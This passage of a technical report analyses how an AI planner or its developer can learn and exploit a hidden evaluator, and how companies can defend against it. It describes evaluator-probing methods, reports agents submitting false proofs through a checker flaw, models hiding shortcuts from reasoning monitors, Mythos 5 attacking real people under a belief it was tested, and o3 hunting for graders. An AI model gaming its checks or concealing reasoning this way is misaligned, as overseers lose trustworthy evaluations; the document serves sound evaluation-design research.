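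When planners share what they learn, only one of them has to find such a flaw. Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 AI agents to work on 71 mathematical problems, with a program to check their proofs. The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker, and word of it spread through a shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, agents began submitting false solutions to the remaining problems, and the checker accepted them. The instructions had forbidden cheating, but 14% of the agents used the flaw, while 24% refused to and 62% never noticed it.

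### Halving the list of candidates

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner who must identify an unknown set by asking questions about it. In a *membership query*, the learner names one item and is told whether it is in the set, which is one bit of information. Submitting a plan for a verdict is a membership query about the set of plans the evaluator accepts.

Suppose the developer has a list of a million rules that the evaluator might be using, including the true one. The developer looks for a schedule that half of the remaining rules would accept and half would reject, submits it, and crosses off every rule that would have given a different verdict. If such a schedule always exists, 20 verdicts are enough, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million.

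A threshold is even easier to find. If the evaluator rejects any schedule with less than a certain amount of spare capacity, the developer can submit a schedule with spare capacity at the midpoint of the possible range, then one at the midpoint of the half that remains, and so on. Ten verdicts locate the threshold to within a thousandth of that range, and the planner can then cut spare capacity to the lowest level that passes.

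Capping the number of acceptances does little to prevent this. With a cap of five, the developer needs at least 43 verdicts to identify one rule among a million and 11 to find the threshold. If the evaluator closes after the first acceptance, the developer has to start with too little spare capacity and raise it in small steps. But the first schedule to pass will then barely meet the threshold, which is what the developer wanted.

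The developer doesn't have to choose the schedules with the evaluator in mind. Angluin describes a majority-vote strategy, which here means predicting the verdict that most of the remaining rules would give for each schedule. Every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of those rules. A developer who starts with a million rules can therefore make at most 19 wrong predictions, however many schedules the planner submits in its ordinary work.

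All this depends on having a list that contains the true rule. The developer may be able to draw up such a list from public knowledge of how engineers build evaluators, but checking each rule on it takes computing power. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list is infeasible in most domains, though some kinds of rule have a structure that makes the list unnecessary.

### Recovering a withheld reason

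One such kind of rule rejects a schedule if it contains any of several forbidden combinations of jobs, such as two particular lines out of service in the same cold week. Angluin shows how to learn rules of this form. The developer starts with a rejected schedule of 100 jobs and moves one job at a time to a harmless date. If the evaluator still rejects the schedule, the job stays there. If the evaluator accepts it, the developer moves the job back, because it is part of a forbidden combination. After at most 100 verdicts, only that combination remains on its original dates.

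If the combination is a pair of jobs, this method produces only two acceptances, so a cap of five acceptances would not stop it. A developer who moves jobs in large blocks can find the pair with about 15 verdicts. Withholding reasons therefore delays a patient developer but does not keep the reasons secret.

The method needs a rejected schedule to start from. Angluin proves that without one, the number of queries needed to work out some rules of this form grows exponentially with the number of jobs. But planners often produce rejected schedules, so the developer will usually have one.

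Learning why a schedule failed often does no harm, since the company doesn't want those two lines out together either. The developer can do more damage by looking for faults that the evaluator ignores. Suppose the developer submits a job that would be risky in any month, once for each month. If the evaluator rejects it for every month except April, the developer has found the missing ice with twelve verdicts.

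### When some verdicts are wrong

Suppose each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The developer can no longer rule out a rule after one disagreement, but can give every rule a weight instead. After each verdict, the developer multiplies the weights of the rules that agree with it by 0.9 and the weights of the others by 0.1, then picks a schedule that splits the total weight in half. The true rule eventually outweighs the rest.

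Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy (Binary) Searching*, analyse methods of this kind. If a share p of verdicts is wrong, one verdict carries at most

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, so finding one rule among N takes about log₂(N)/I(p) verdicts, plus some more for certainty. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that for searches along an ordered list, such as the search for a threshold, no method can do substantially better. For a million rules, the formula gives:

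| Share of wrong verdicts | Bits per verdict | Verdicts needed, at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 22 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 38 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 106 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 690 |

Even a crude method works at an error rate of 10%. The developer could ask each of the 20 questions seven times and take the majority answer. This requires 140 verdicts and finds the wrong rule about 5% of the time.

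Errors in the verdicts therefore slow the developer's search for the rule without preventing it, and they make the evaluator less useful. If an evaluator were wrong 40% of the time, 200 queries would not be enough to work out its rule, but it would also accept two out of every five bad schedules.

The calculation assumes that the same schedule can get a different verdict when the developer submits it again. If the evaluator always makes the same mistake on the same schedule, the mistake is part of its rule, and the developer can learn it like any other part.

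### Rules that verdicts barely reveal

Some rules are very hard to learn from verdicts. Suppose the evaluator rejects exactly one of M plans and accepts the others. Each acceptance rules out only the plan submitted, so finding the rejected one can take M − 1 queries. Angluin proves this for sets with a single member. If M is a million, a developer with 200 queries has a 0.02% chance of finding the rejected plan.

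More detailed answers don't always help. Angluin also describes a collection of N sets, called the "double sunflower", for which a learner may need N − 1 queries even if it can ask six kinds of question, five of which can return a counterexample when the answer is no.

These rules are hard to learn because their verdicts are almost always the same. If the developer expects one of the two verdicts with probability q, the evaluator's answer gives on average 1 bit of information when q is 50%, 0.29 bits when it is 5%, and 0.00002 bits when it is one in a million. Cryptographers can also build rules whose verdicts vary as much as coin tosses and that nobody can feasibly predict without a secret key, but those verdicts would be unrelated to the quality of a schedule.

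A rule that rejects one plan in a million is nearly useless as a check. If a tenth of the planner's schedules are bad, the evaluator will accept almost all of the bad ones. The developer also doesn't need to identify the rule, because they can assume that the evaluator accepts everything and be wrong about only one plan. Angluin distinguishes exact identification from approximate identification, in which the learner may be wrong about a small share of items. For sets with a single member, approximate identification takes exponentially fewer queries.

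An evaluator that catches a tenth of all schedules has to give varied verdicts, but most of what they reveal may be harmless. If the company has published its requirements, the developer can predict the verdict on most schedules and learns only from the unexpected ones. Suppose the evaluator departs from the published requirements on one schedule in a thousand, and these errors follow no pattern. Each verdict then reveals at most about 0.011 bits about the errors, and 200 verdicts reveal at most 2.3 bits, so the evaluator would be hard to exploit while still being useful.

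However, the errors must follow no pattern, and a systematic flaw does follow one. The missing April ice may affect only a few of the schedules a planner normally produces, but it affects every schedule with a risky job in April. A developer who suspects the flaw can submit one of those schedules. Because the verdict is then hard to predict, it can reveal close to a full bit of information. To make its evaluator hard to learn, the company therefore has to remove the large, regular errors, since secrecy protects them much less well than small, scattered ones.

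### Identifying the judge

The developer's list of candidates may be very short if the hidden evaluator is a language model. Suppose it is one of eight publicly available models with known instructions. The developer can run all eight on thousands of borderline schedules without using any queries, then select schedules on which they disagree. If each schedule splits the remaining candidates in half, three verdicts identify the evaluator. The developer can then query a copy of it without limit.

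Atla, a company that trains models to evaluate other models, designed an experiment to test whether AI agents can identify a judge through conversation and adapt to it. An agent talks to a judge in three parallel threads, and is given the judge's real name in one, a false name in another, and no name in the third. With N possible judges, an agent that names the right one more than 1/N of the time has inferred something about it. If the agent also scores better with the real name than with a false one, it has adapted its answers to that judge. Atla's account describes the design and its plans for repeated measurements, but gives no results.

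The closest published results are in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed models a single response, such as a mathematical solution or a summary, and asked which model family had written it. The nine models in the study came from five families. Many recognised their own family more than 90% of the time but did much worse with others. Accuracy was 33.8% when the other model was released before the guessing model's training cutoff, and 14.9% when it was released later.

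GPT models' figure for recognising their own family may be high partly because they tend to name that family. On mathematics, they scored only 0.37 at recognising GPT models, on a scale from 0 to 1 that also penalises false identifications.

In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues had each model answer the same question twice, once knowing which model would judge the answer and once not. The judge then chose between the two answers. The researchers found that models can use the judge's name to tailor an answer to its preferences. They gave the models the name, so the experiment does not show that the models could have worked it out themselves.

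The guessing models also had a whole response to study, whereas a bare verdict has no style to recognise. A written explanation of a rejection could reveal which model is the judge. The grid company can make identification harder by using a judge that the developer can't run, such as a model it has trained privately on its own engineers' decisions.

### When verdicts enter training

So far the developer or the planner has had to reason about the evaluator, but training can exploit a flaw without that reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a planner proposes schedules, an evaluator scores them, and a training program adjusts the planner to produce more schedules like those that scored well. A run with 1,000 rounds of 500 schedules uses 500,000 verdicts. On 10,000 cases, the margin of error for that many verdicts is more than four times the whole range of scores.

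Suppose a planner puts a risky job in April in 5% of its schedules. Because the cases contain no April ice, those schedules pass 60% of the time and the others 50%. If each round of training makes the planner imitate the schedules that passed, the odds of a risky April job grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 20 rounds, 67% of the schedules contain one, and after 30 rounds 93% do. The developer may not know about the flaw, and the planner's reasoning need not mention it.

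An evaluator used in this way is no longer held out. The same training method works on language models that act as judges. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (Alazraki, Tan and colleagues) describes training a model to write instructions for a second model, using a judge's scores for the second model's answers as the reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that when an imperfect monitor's penalties are part of the reward, training can favour violations that the monitor misses.

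Google has measured a related effect. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and its monitors read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning, the company analysed a training run it had already carried out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, singled out:

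| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts. If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the beginning, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%.

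Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts stayed about equally common throughout that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the other one. The run with the pressure was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Google says in its report, as quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use their findings to harden its systems. This still passes information from the monitors to the developer, but repairing a faulty training task removes the opportunity for a shortcut, whereas training that puts pressure on the model's reasoning can teach it to stop mentioning the shortcut.

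The grid company should check its own records for the same kind of leak. It has carried out only schedules that the evaluator accepted, so a planner trained on those schedules learns from the evaluator's acceptances even if nobody gives it a verdict. The company can reduce the harm by adding what happened on the grid afterwards to the training data. If a line failed under ice in April, that would then count against the schedule even though the evaluator had accepted it.

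## Guessing a hidden evaluator without querying it

A planner can prepare for an evaluator it has never queried. Grid engineers routinely check whether a network survives the loss of any one line or transformer, so anyone who has read their textbooks will expect such failures among the 10,000 cases, along with a very cold week and a windless one. A planner trained on the published literature has the same information, and may also know which weather archive and simulation software most engineers use. Keeping the evaluator secret therefore hides only the parts that such a planner would not predict.

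### Four ways to fit a program to its test

Gallego's experiment, in which models wrote programs for graphics processors, shows what they do when they get no results from the hidden test. There were 22 tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, and each of the three models attempted nearly all of them once. A run lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model saw the task description, the best program so far, and the speed and correctness of its last attempt on about three known configurations. The hidden configuration could be a new problem size, new parameters, or data with a different distribution. A program could read the parameters while it ran, and the task description required it to work for any parameters.

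Of the 53 programs, 16 lost their gain. Two of these had reached the limits of the hardware, and the rest failed in three different ways. The table also includes the four programs that passed with code written for a disclosed configuration. Speeds are relative to the original program.

| What went wrong | Programs | Example | Known | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model tuned the measured branch and neglected the others | 9 | GPT-5.5 wrote fast code for certain grid sizes and a slow general method for the rest | 2.95× | 0.23× |
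| An unmeasured branch gave wrong results | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a second kind of arithmetic with a wrong constant | 36.5× | failed |
| The model copied the hidden configuration from the description | 4 (all passed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a branch for the hash function that the description named | 10.4× | 15.7× |
| The method relied on a pattern in the known data | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that points would fall evenly into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |

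The nine programs with a neglected branch all gave correct results on the hidden configuration, so they would have passed a hidden test that checked only correctness. The wrong constant in the second example was off by 5 in about 9 billion. No known configuration ran that code, so no feedback could have exposed the mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote the same routine with the right constant. Its program ran 46 times as fast as the original on the known configurations and 27 times as fast on the hidden one.

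In the bucket example, Gemini gave each bucket a single worker. About 38% of the points in the hidden data went to one bucket, and its worker held up everything else. Gallego recommends a text search for branches that depend on the configuration as a simple first check, but it would have missed this program, which has no such branches. Written rules also did little to prevent the problem. One task description forbade programs from fixing a certain parameter in advance, but the winning program read the parameter while running, as required, and then branched on its value.

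The results come from one Apple M1 Pro chip, with a single run for each task and model. If the 53 programs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 20% to 44%. Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs. One gave almost the same result, one lost speed on the hidden configuration again but through different code, and one found no improvement. An AI model classified the failures, and a second model that hadn't seen its answers agreed on 15 of 21 programs. The two models agreed on whether the program was fitted to the test for 18 of the 21.

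### Removing the disclosure

When Gallego removed the disclosure, the programs no longer contained special code for the disclosed configurations, but one other program contained code for a hidden configuration that its model had guessed. The number of programs that passed the hidden test hardly changed, from seven of nine with the disclosure to eight without it.

On two of the three affected tasks, a good general program handles the hidden configuration anyway. The third task's hidden configuration needs different arithmetic because its modulus (the number the program divides by to take remainders) is much larger. On this task, GPT-5.5's program became slower than the original without the disclosure, which Gallego takes as evidence that the leak had concealed a failure. The other two models did better without the disclosure. Opus 4.7 went from wrong results to 2.29 times the original speed,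 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0.54 to 2.17 times. With one run per condition, some of this must be luck. The experiment is better evidence that disclosure leads models to write special code than that it decides which programs pass.

GPT-5.5 wrote the only program that had special code without any disclosure. The task was to compute long chains of hashes for digital signatures. The known configurations used 16-byte hashes and the hidden one used 32-byte hashes, the usual length in a public signature scheme called SPHINCS+. The model wrote and tuned code for a range of lengths that included 32 bytes, so the program ran about 21 times as fast as the original on both the known and hidden configurations. The guess did no harm here, but the hidden test could no longer show how the program would handle a length the model had not anticipated.

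The hidden modulus is just as public, since cryptographic standards use only a handful of moduli. But no model wrote a branch for it once the description stopped naming it. Such a branch would not have raised the loop's score, which counted only the known configurations. A planner that aims to pass the hidden evaluator could benefit from guessing, so the experiment probably understates how much such a planner would guess.

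### When there are too many values to guess

Gallego proves that this kind of guessing fails when no single value is likely. Suppose a program has special code for L particular values and treats all others alike. If no value has a probability above μ, the chance that a randomly drawn hidden value is one of those L is at most Lμ. A program with 128 branches can cover every modulus on a short list. But if the hidden value is a problem size drawn from 100,000 equally likely ones, the chance that the program covers it is about 0.13%.

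The theorem also applies to a hidden sample of N cases from which the developer gets feedback. Special code lifts the measured score above the true score only if its values turn up more often in the sample than in the population. A value with probability μ turns up about Nμ times, with a typical deviation of √(Nμ). If a program's score on a case can differ from a neutral score by at most σ in either direction, the expected excess is at most

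(2σ/N) × L × √(Nμ) = 2σL√(μ/N).

For 128 branches, 2,048 cases and 100,000 possible values, that is less than 2% of σ. In a simulated attack of the same size on values from a short list, the score rose by about 14% of σ.

The proof covers only code that names single values. A program can instead group values into ranges, each common enough to exploit. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, grouping inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming single values did. The theorem gives the grid company little protection, because a planner that reacts to the weather would naturally use ranges, with one rule for all weeks below −10 °C instead of a rule for one week in January 2019.

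It also doesn't cover assumptions about the data, such as evenly filled buckets. A test can catch these only if its hidden cases differ from the known ones in a way the planner didn't expect. Two of GPT-5.5's programs had fast code for grid sizes that were powers of two. According to Gallego, the hidden test caught them only because its sizes, 192 and 1,536, aren't powers of two.

### A large secret that is easy to prepare for

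Bits are a good measure of what verdicts reveal but a poor measure of how well a secret resists preparation. Suppose the company secretly draws 50 cases from a public list of 200. There are about 4.5 × 10^47 possible choices, so the secret holds about 158 bits, and nobody could guess it. But a planner can prepare for all 200 cases, and then it doesn't matter which 50 the company drew.

Partial preparation also helps. A planner that can handle 150 of the 200 cases will handle about 75% of the hidden 50, give or take 5 points. So the hidden cases measure fairly accurately how much of the list the planner has covered, but they don't measure its performance outside the list.

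A longer list of test cases doesn't necessarily give more protection. A library of a million cases might combine 500 weather patterns, 400 equipment failures and 5 levels of demand. If their effects simply add up, a planner has to prepare for only 905 conditions. The company gets more protection from combinations whose factors interact, such as a failure that matters only in high wind, because the planner can't prepare for them one factor at a time.

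The company may want the planner to prepare for the whole list. If the 200 cases are the loss of each of the network's 200 lines, the company needs a schedule that survives all of them. If they are storms from a weather archive, they stand for future storms. A planner could then pass by moving every risky job off the dates of the archived storms, although the next storm will come on another date.

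Special code for listed cases, such as the three branches that Opus 4.7 tuned equally well, is therefore not a sign of gaming unless the planner neglects the cases that the list represents. The company can check this by scoring the finished schedule on 1,000 newly simulated storms. That score has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so a schedule that gets 0.95 on the list and 0.80 on the new storms has clearly been fitted to the list.

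### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. This rule is now called *Kerckhoffs's principle*. Too many people know a cipher's method for it to stay secret for long, and replacing the method is expensive, while a key is short and easy to change.

A company can assume that the planner knows exactly how the evaluator generates its cases, and keep only a fresh random draw secret. It draws the 10,000 cases after receiving the finished schedule. The margin for that schedule is then 1.2 points regardless of what the planner knows about the generator, because the cases didn't exist when the planner chose the schedule.

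The draw has to be unpredictable. If an engineer seeds the random number generator with the date, a developer with a copy of the generator can reproduce every case. A 32-bit seed is also too short if the company uses the same cases for several queries. It has only 4.3 billion possible values, so the verdicts on 32 well-chosen queries could in principle identify the seed and reveal all 10,000 cases. A 256-bit seed is just as easy to use and has far too many possible values to search.

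Kerckhoffs's principle, that a good cipher is no weaker when the enemy knows the method, works less well for evaluators. Revealing the case generator to a planner also reveals the generator's gaps, such as the missing April ice, and drawing new cases does not fill them. The company therefore has to find and close those gaps before it relies on the draw.

### Recognising a test and knowing its criterion

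Much of the evidence that AI systems see through tests concerns whether they notice a test rather than whether they know how to pass it. In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it in 96% of episodes. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives this figure in its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

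A model that almost always considers whether it is being tested may still answer wrongly. Measuring its accuracy would also require knowing the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell from records of real use. Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in July 2026, when it tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task during an AISI test of its hacking skills. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated reruns of the situation, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its written belief that it was in a test may therefore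 have been partly an excuse.

A model can also recognise a test correctly but be wrong about what the test rewards. OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described. It gives the example of a model that realises it is in a safety test, where the right behaviour is to refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that the test rewards obedience. During part of the training of o3, a 2025 model, the share of safety tests in which the model mentioned being in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of the tests, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what earned a reward, but it didn't settle on one and misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start.

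Recognising a test can still change what a model does. Anthropic had an investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity in audit transcripts, and a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

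In the grid example, the planner knows that every schedule it submits goes to an evaluator, but this doesn't reveal any of the evaluator's cases. A finished schedule also stays the same after the test. Recognising a test matters more when the company tests a program that will go on making decisions, such as one that reschedules work after a failure, because that program could behave well only while it detects a test. It would need to know very little else, because "behave well" is an easy criterion to guess.

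### Can a capable planner infer any evaluator?

The argument that a planner can guess a hidden evaluator without querying it starts from the evaluator's purpose. The company's evaluator has to accept schedules that keep the power on and reject those that don't, so a planner that understands power grids can predict most of its verdicts. The other verdicts depend on the engineers' mistakes and simplifications, whose causes the planner can study, such as a gap in a public weather archive or a textbook formula that ignores ice. If every plausible evaluator uses the same archive, the planner can exploit the gap without working out which evaluator the company built. Engineers have to foresee the planner's ideas to block them, and a planner more capable than they are will find it easier to predict what they block.

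Models already reason this way. In OpenAI's tests, o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for an impossible coding task, and whether a program would score its answer by keywords. It sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Newer models may do more of this without writing it down. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected. For example, according to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed problems of about 6 minutes. A planner with that ability could work out a lot about an evaluator without leaving a record for the company to read.

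But even a very intelligent planner cannot predict a fair random draw, so it cannot fit a schedule to cases that the company has yet to draw. It also cannot infer some facts about the grid. Suppose the company's inspectors have found 12 weak transformers among 2,000, and the evaluator simulates their failure. Without the inspection reports or any other clue, the planner has a 0.6% chance of picking a weak transformer on one guess. It can protect itself only by making the schedule safe against the failure of any of the 2,000, which the company would want anyway.

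The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the evaluator as a whole. A planner that can't tell which of 20 evaluators it faces may look for a schedule that passes them all. If each evaluator has a one-half chance of missing April ice, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 miss it is about one in a million, so a schedule that passes them all almost certainly has to be safe in April. But if all 20 take their weather from the same archive, and it omits the ice, they all miss it, and the planner gains nothing from knowing which one the company uses. A company therefore gains more from building its evaluator on unusual data than from hiding an ordinary one.

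Query limits also make guessing riskier. Suppose the planner assigns a 30% chance to the evaluator ignoring April ice. If it has only one submission, a schedule that relies on this flaw will probably fail, so one that accounts for the ice is the better choice. With 20 submissions, it can test the guess first with little risk.

A capable system therefore can't infer the parts of an evaluator that come from fresh random draws or from facts that only the company has measured. It could plausibly infer flaws that come from public data and common practice, and better models will find more of them. Gallego's results don't show how soon, because the models tested were weaker than GPT-6 Astra and had no reason to guess.

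The company can estimate how much of its evaluator can be guessed. Before the first query, it gives several strong models the public task description and asks each to list the hidden evaluator's cases and likely flaws. Its staff then compare the lists with the real evaluator, without showing the models the result. If the lists describe 7,000 of the 10,000 cases closely enough to prepare for them, secrecy protects at most the other 3,000. If any list mentions April ice, the company should assume that the planner knows about it too. If no list mentions a case or flaw, that is weaker evidence that the planner will miss it, since the planner may be better at guessing than the models the company asked.

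## Rotating, randomising and retiring evaluators

A developer learns nothing from verdicts on one set of cases about the chance errors in a freshly drawn set. If the grid company replaces all 10,000 cases, the relevant transcript starts again at zero bits. But the developer keeps what it has learned about how the company builds and scores its cases, and it can learn more from each new set.

### Why a random draw rewards breadth

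*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A *task* is any measure of performance, from a single question to a whole benchmark. For the grid company, a task could be one kind of situation, such as windless weeks. The evaluator cares about performance on all tasks, weighted by their importance in the world, but it knows only some of them, and the developer may know others.

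If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's score depends only on that set, so it has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that a published fixed set cannot guarantee the best outcome if it leaves out any possible tasks. Their proof adds an important task outside the set, and the model that does best on that task does not maximise the published score.

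Suppose instead that the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task at random after the developer has chosen a model. The developer then does best by maximising its average score over the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by their probability. The evaluator's loss from this choice is at most

4B × TV(μ, π),

where μ is the real importance of each task, π is the probability the developer gives it, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. If the developer's beliefs match the real importance of the tasks, the loss is zero.

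For example, suppose that cold weeks, windless weeks, line failures and ice are equally important, but the company tests only the first three. A developer who has read the list of tests ignores ice, while one who thinks all four are equally likely to be tested prepares for ice too. The secret draw works here because the developer overestimates how much the evaluator covers. It doesn't help with ice if the developer has worked out that ice is missing, or has never thought of ice.

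### What repeated draws teach

In the repeated game, the evaluator draws k tasks in each round and reveals them along with the score. The developer starts with correct beliefs about which tasks matter and gives them the weight of F observations, where F is the number of tasks in the universe. After t rounds it has also seen kt real draws, which make up a share kt/(kt + F) of its evidence. Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator's loss is at most

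4B × kt/(kt + F).

In the example with four hazards, the developer at first gives ice a probability of 25%. After 30 draws without ice, this probability falls to 1/34, or about 3%, so preparing for ice is hardly worth the effort.

With 400 tasks and three revealed per round, the developer's share of real evidence is 8% after 12 rounds and 60% after 200. The bound stops being useful after about 44 rounds, because it then exceeds B, the most the evaluator could lose. It also depends on how much weight the developer gives its initial beliefs, and a developer who gives them less weight than F observations will learn faster.

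Fresh tasks from the same source don't prevent this. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator that creates new two-player card games on demand, to test how language models behave as economic agents. A developer can't memorise the games in advance, but can still learn what kinds of games the generator makes. This is harmless if those games cover the situations that matter.

If they don't, the evaluator has to change the source. Truong and colleagues describe an evaluator that finds a gap in its coverage each round and moves a share ρ of its weight to tasks near the gap. It can find gaps through users' complaints, audits, or checks on whether models' rankings depend on the choice of tasks. For the grid company, a line failure that the evaluator did not predict would be such a complaint. As the weight moves, the developer's old observations go out of date, so the developer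 never has more than about k/ρ useful ones, and their share of its evidence levels off at k/(ρF + k).

### How many tasks to reveal

Revealing fewer tasks slows the developer's learning but makes the score noisier. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of σ, the average over k tasks has a variance of about σ²/k. Truong and colleagues add the two costs:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρF + k).

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(ρF + k) = k√(ρF), so the best number is

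k* = σρF / (√(ρF) − σ).

For 400 tasks, a correction rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, ρF is 40 and k* is 3.4. Among whole numbers, 3 is slightly better than 4.

| Tasks revealed per round | Noise | Leakage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.506 |

If correction is so slow that ρF is below σ², the formula has no best value, and the evaluator should reveal as many tasks as it can. The developer will learn the distribution anyway, so the evaluator may as well get a precise score.

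The answer of three tasks is only a rough guide. The formula adds a variance to a bound on lost performance, which are different kinds of quantity, and it omits the factor of 4 in the earlier bound. Restoring that factor lowers the best number to 2, while using the standard deviation instead of the variance raises it to 6. A score from three tasks also has a standard deviation of 29 points, which makes it far too noisy for deciding on one schedule. The grid company can avoid most of this trade-off by scoring every schedule on all its cases and revealing only the verdict.

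Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They extracted eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions, then built a pool of 400 tasks that need different mixtures of those skills. A simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the skills. The evaluator knew only 90 of the tasks, which used four of the skills.

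In a single round with a hidden draw, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best possible result. With a published test, the developer never got beyond the four skills it covered. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

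The formula for k* did less well. At a correction rate of 0.01 it recommended about 10 tasks, while the best number in the simulation was 3. At a rate of 0.1 it recommended about 12 and the best was 34, though a wide range of numbers did almost as well. Both runs used a standard deviation of √2, but scores between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. The simulated developer also reasons exactly as the theory assumes, and it is still unknown whether real developers would broaden their training in response to a hidden draw.

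### Evaluators that share errors

The company could also rotate whole evaluators, each with its own simulator and scoring code. Suppose each one's error on a schedule has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.6. Each error then consists of a common part with variance 0.6 and a private part with variance 0.4. Averaging N evaluators shrinks only the private part, so the variance of the average error is

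0.6 + 0.4/N.

That is 0.8 for two evaluators and 0.64 for ten. However many the company averages, 60% of the error variance remains.

Rotation can even help a planner find the common part, because averaging the scores of past evaluators shrinks their private errors, just as averaging several first-round scores does. Suppose the planner picks, from its 100 equally good schedules, the one with the highest average score from N past evaluators. The next evaluator, which it has never queried, will overrate that schedule by an average of

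2.5 × 0.6 / √(0.6 + 0.4/N)

standard deviations. This is 1.5 after one evaluator and 1.9 after twelve. Bare verdicts would slow the planner down, but they contain the same common errors.

If the correlation were 0.2, the figures would be 0.5 and 1.0. The company therefore gains more from making its evaluators different than from rotating them often. It could use another weather archive, another simulation program and engineers who haven't seen the old evaluator. To check whether this worked, it has to compare the evaluators' errors on schedules whose results it knows from operating the grid. Agreement between their scores isn't enough to show that they share errors, because both may be right.

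### Replacing reward models

Developers of language models already replace evaluators when they train on human feedback. They train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model eventually exploits the reward model's errors, so many developers collect new preferences on the latest answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process. These reward models are not held out, so replacement has to work under harder conditions than it would for the grid company's evaluator.

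Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the true score in place of people, while most of the reward models used in training had 70 million. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once training had moved the language model far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. The gains flattened after three rounds, and slight overfitting remained after four.

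The improvement came largely from new data. The best results came from training each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far, including new preferences about answers the language model had just learned to give. Averaging the past reward models did hardly better than using the newest one alone, though it helped more when the reward models were larger. The small reward models all started from the same pretrained model, so shared errors may partly explain why averaging them helped so little.

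Resetting the language model to its original state between rounds was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's model, it overfitted again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. A company that replaces its evaluator should therefore also consider going back to a version of the planner that was never trained with the old evaluator.

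Each replacement in this experiment required preferences on 1,000 instructions, a new reward model and another full training run.

### Question pools in computerised exams

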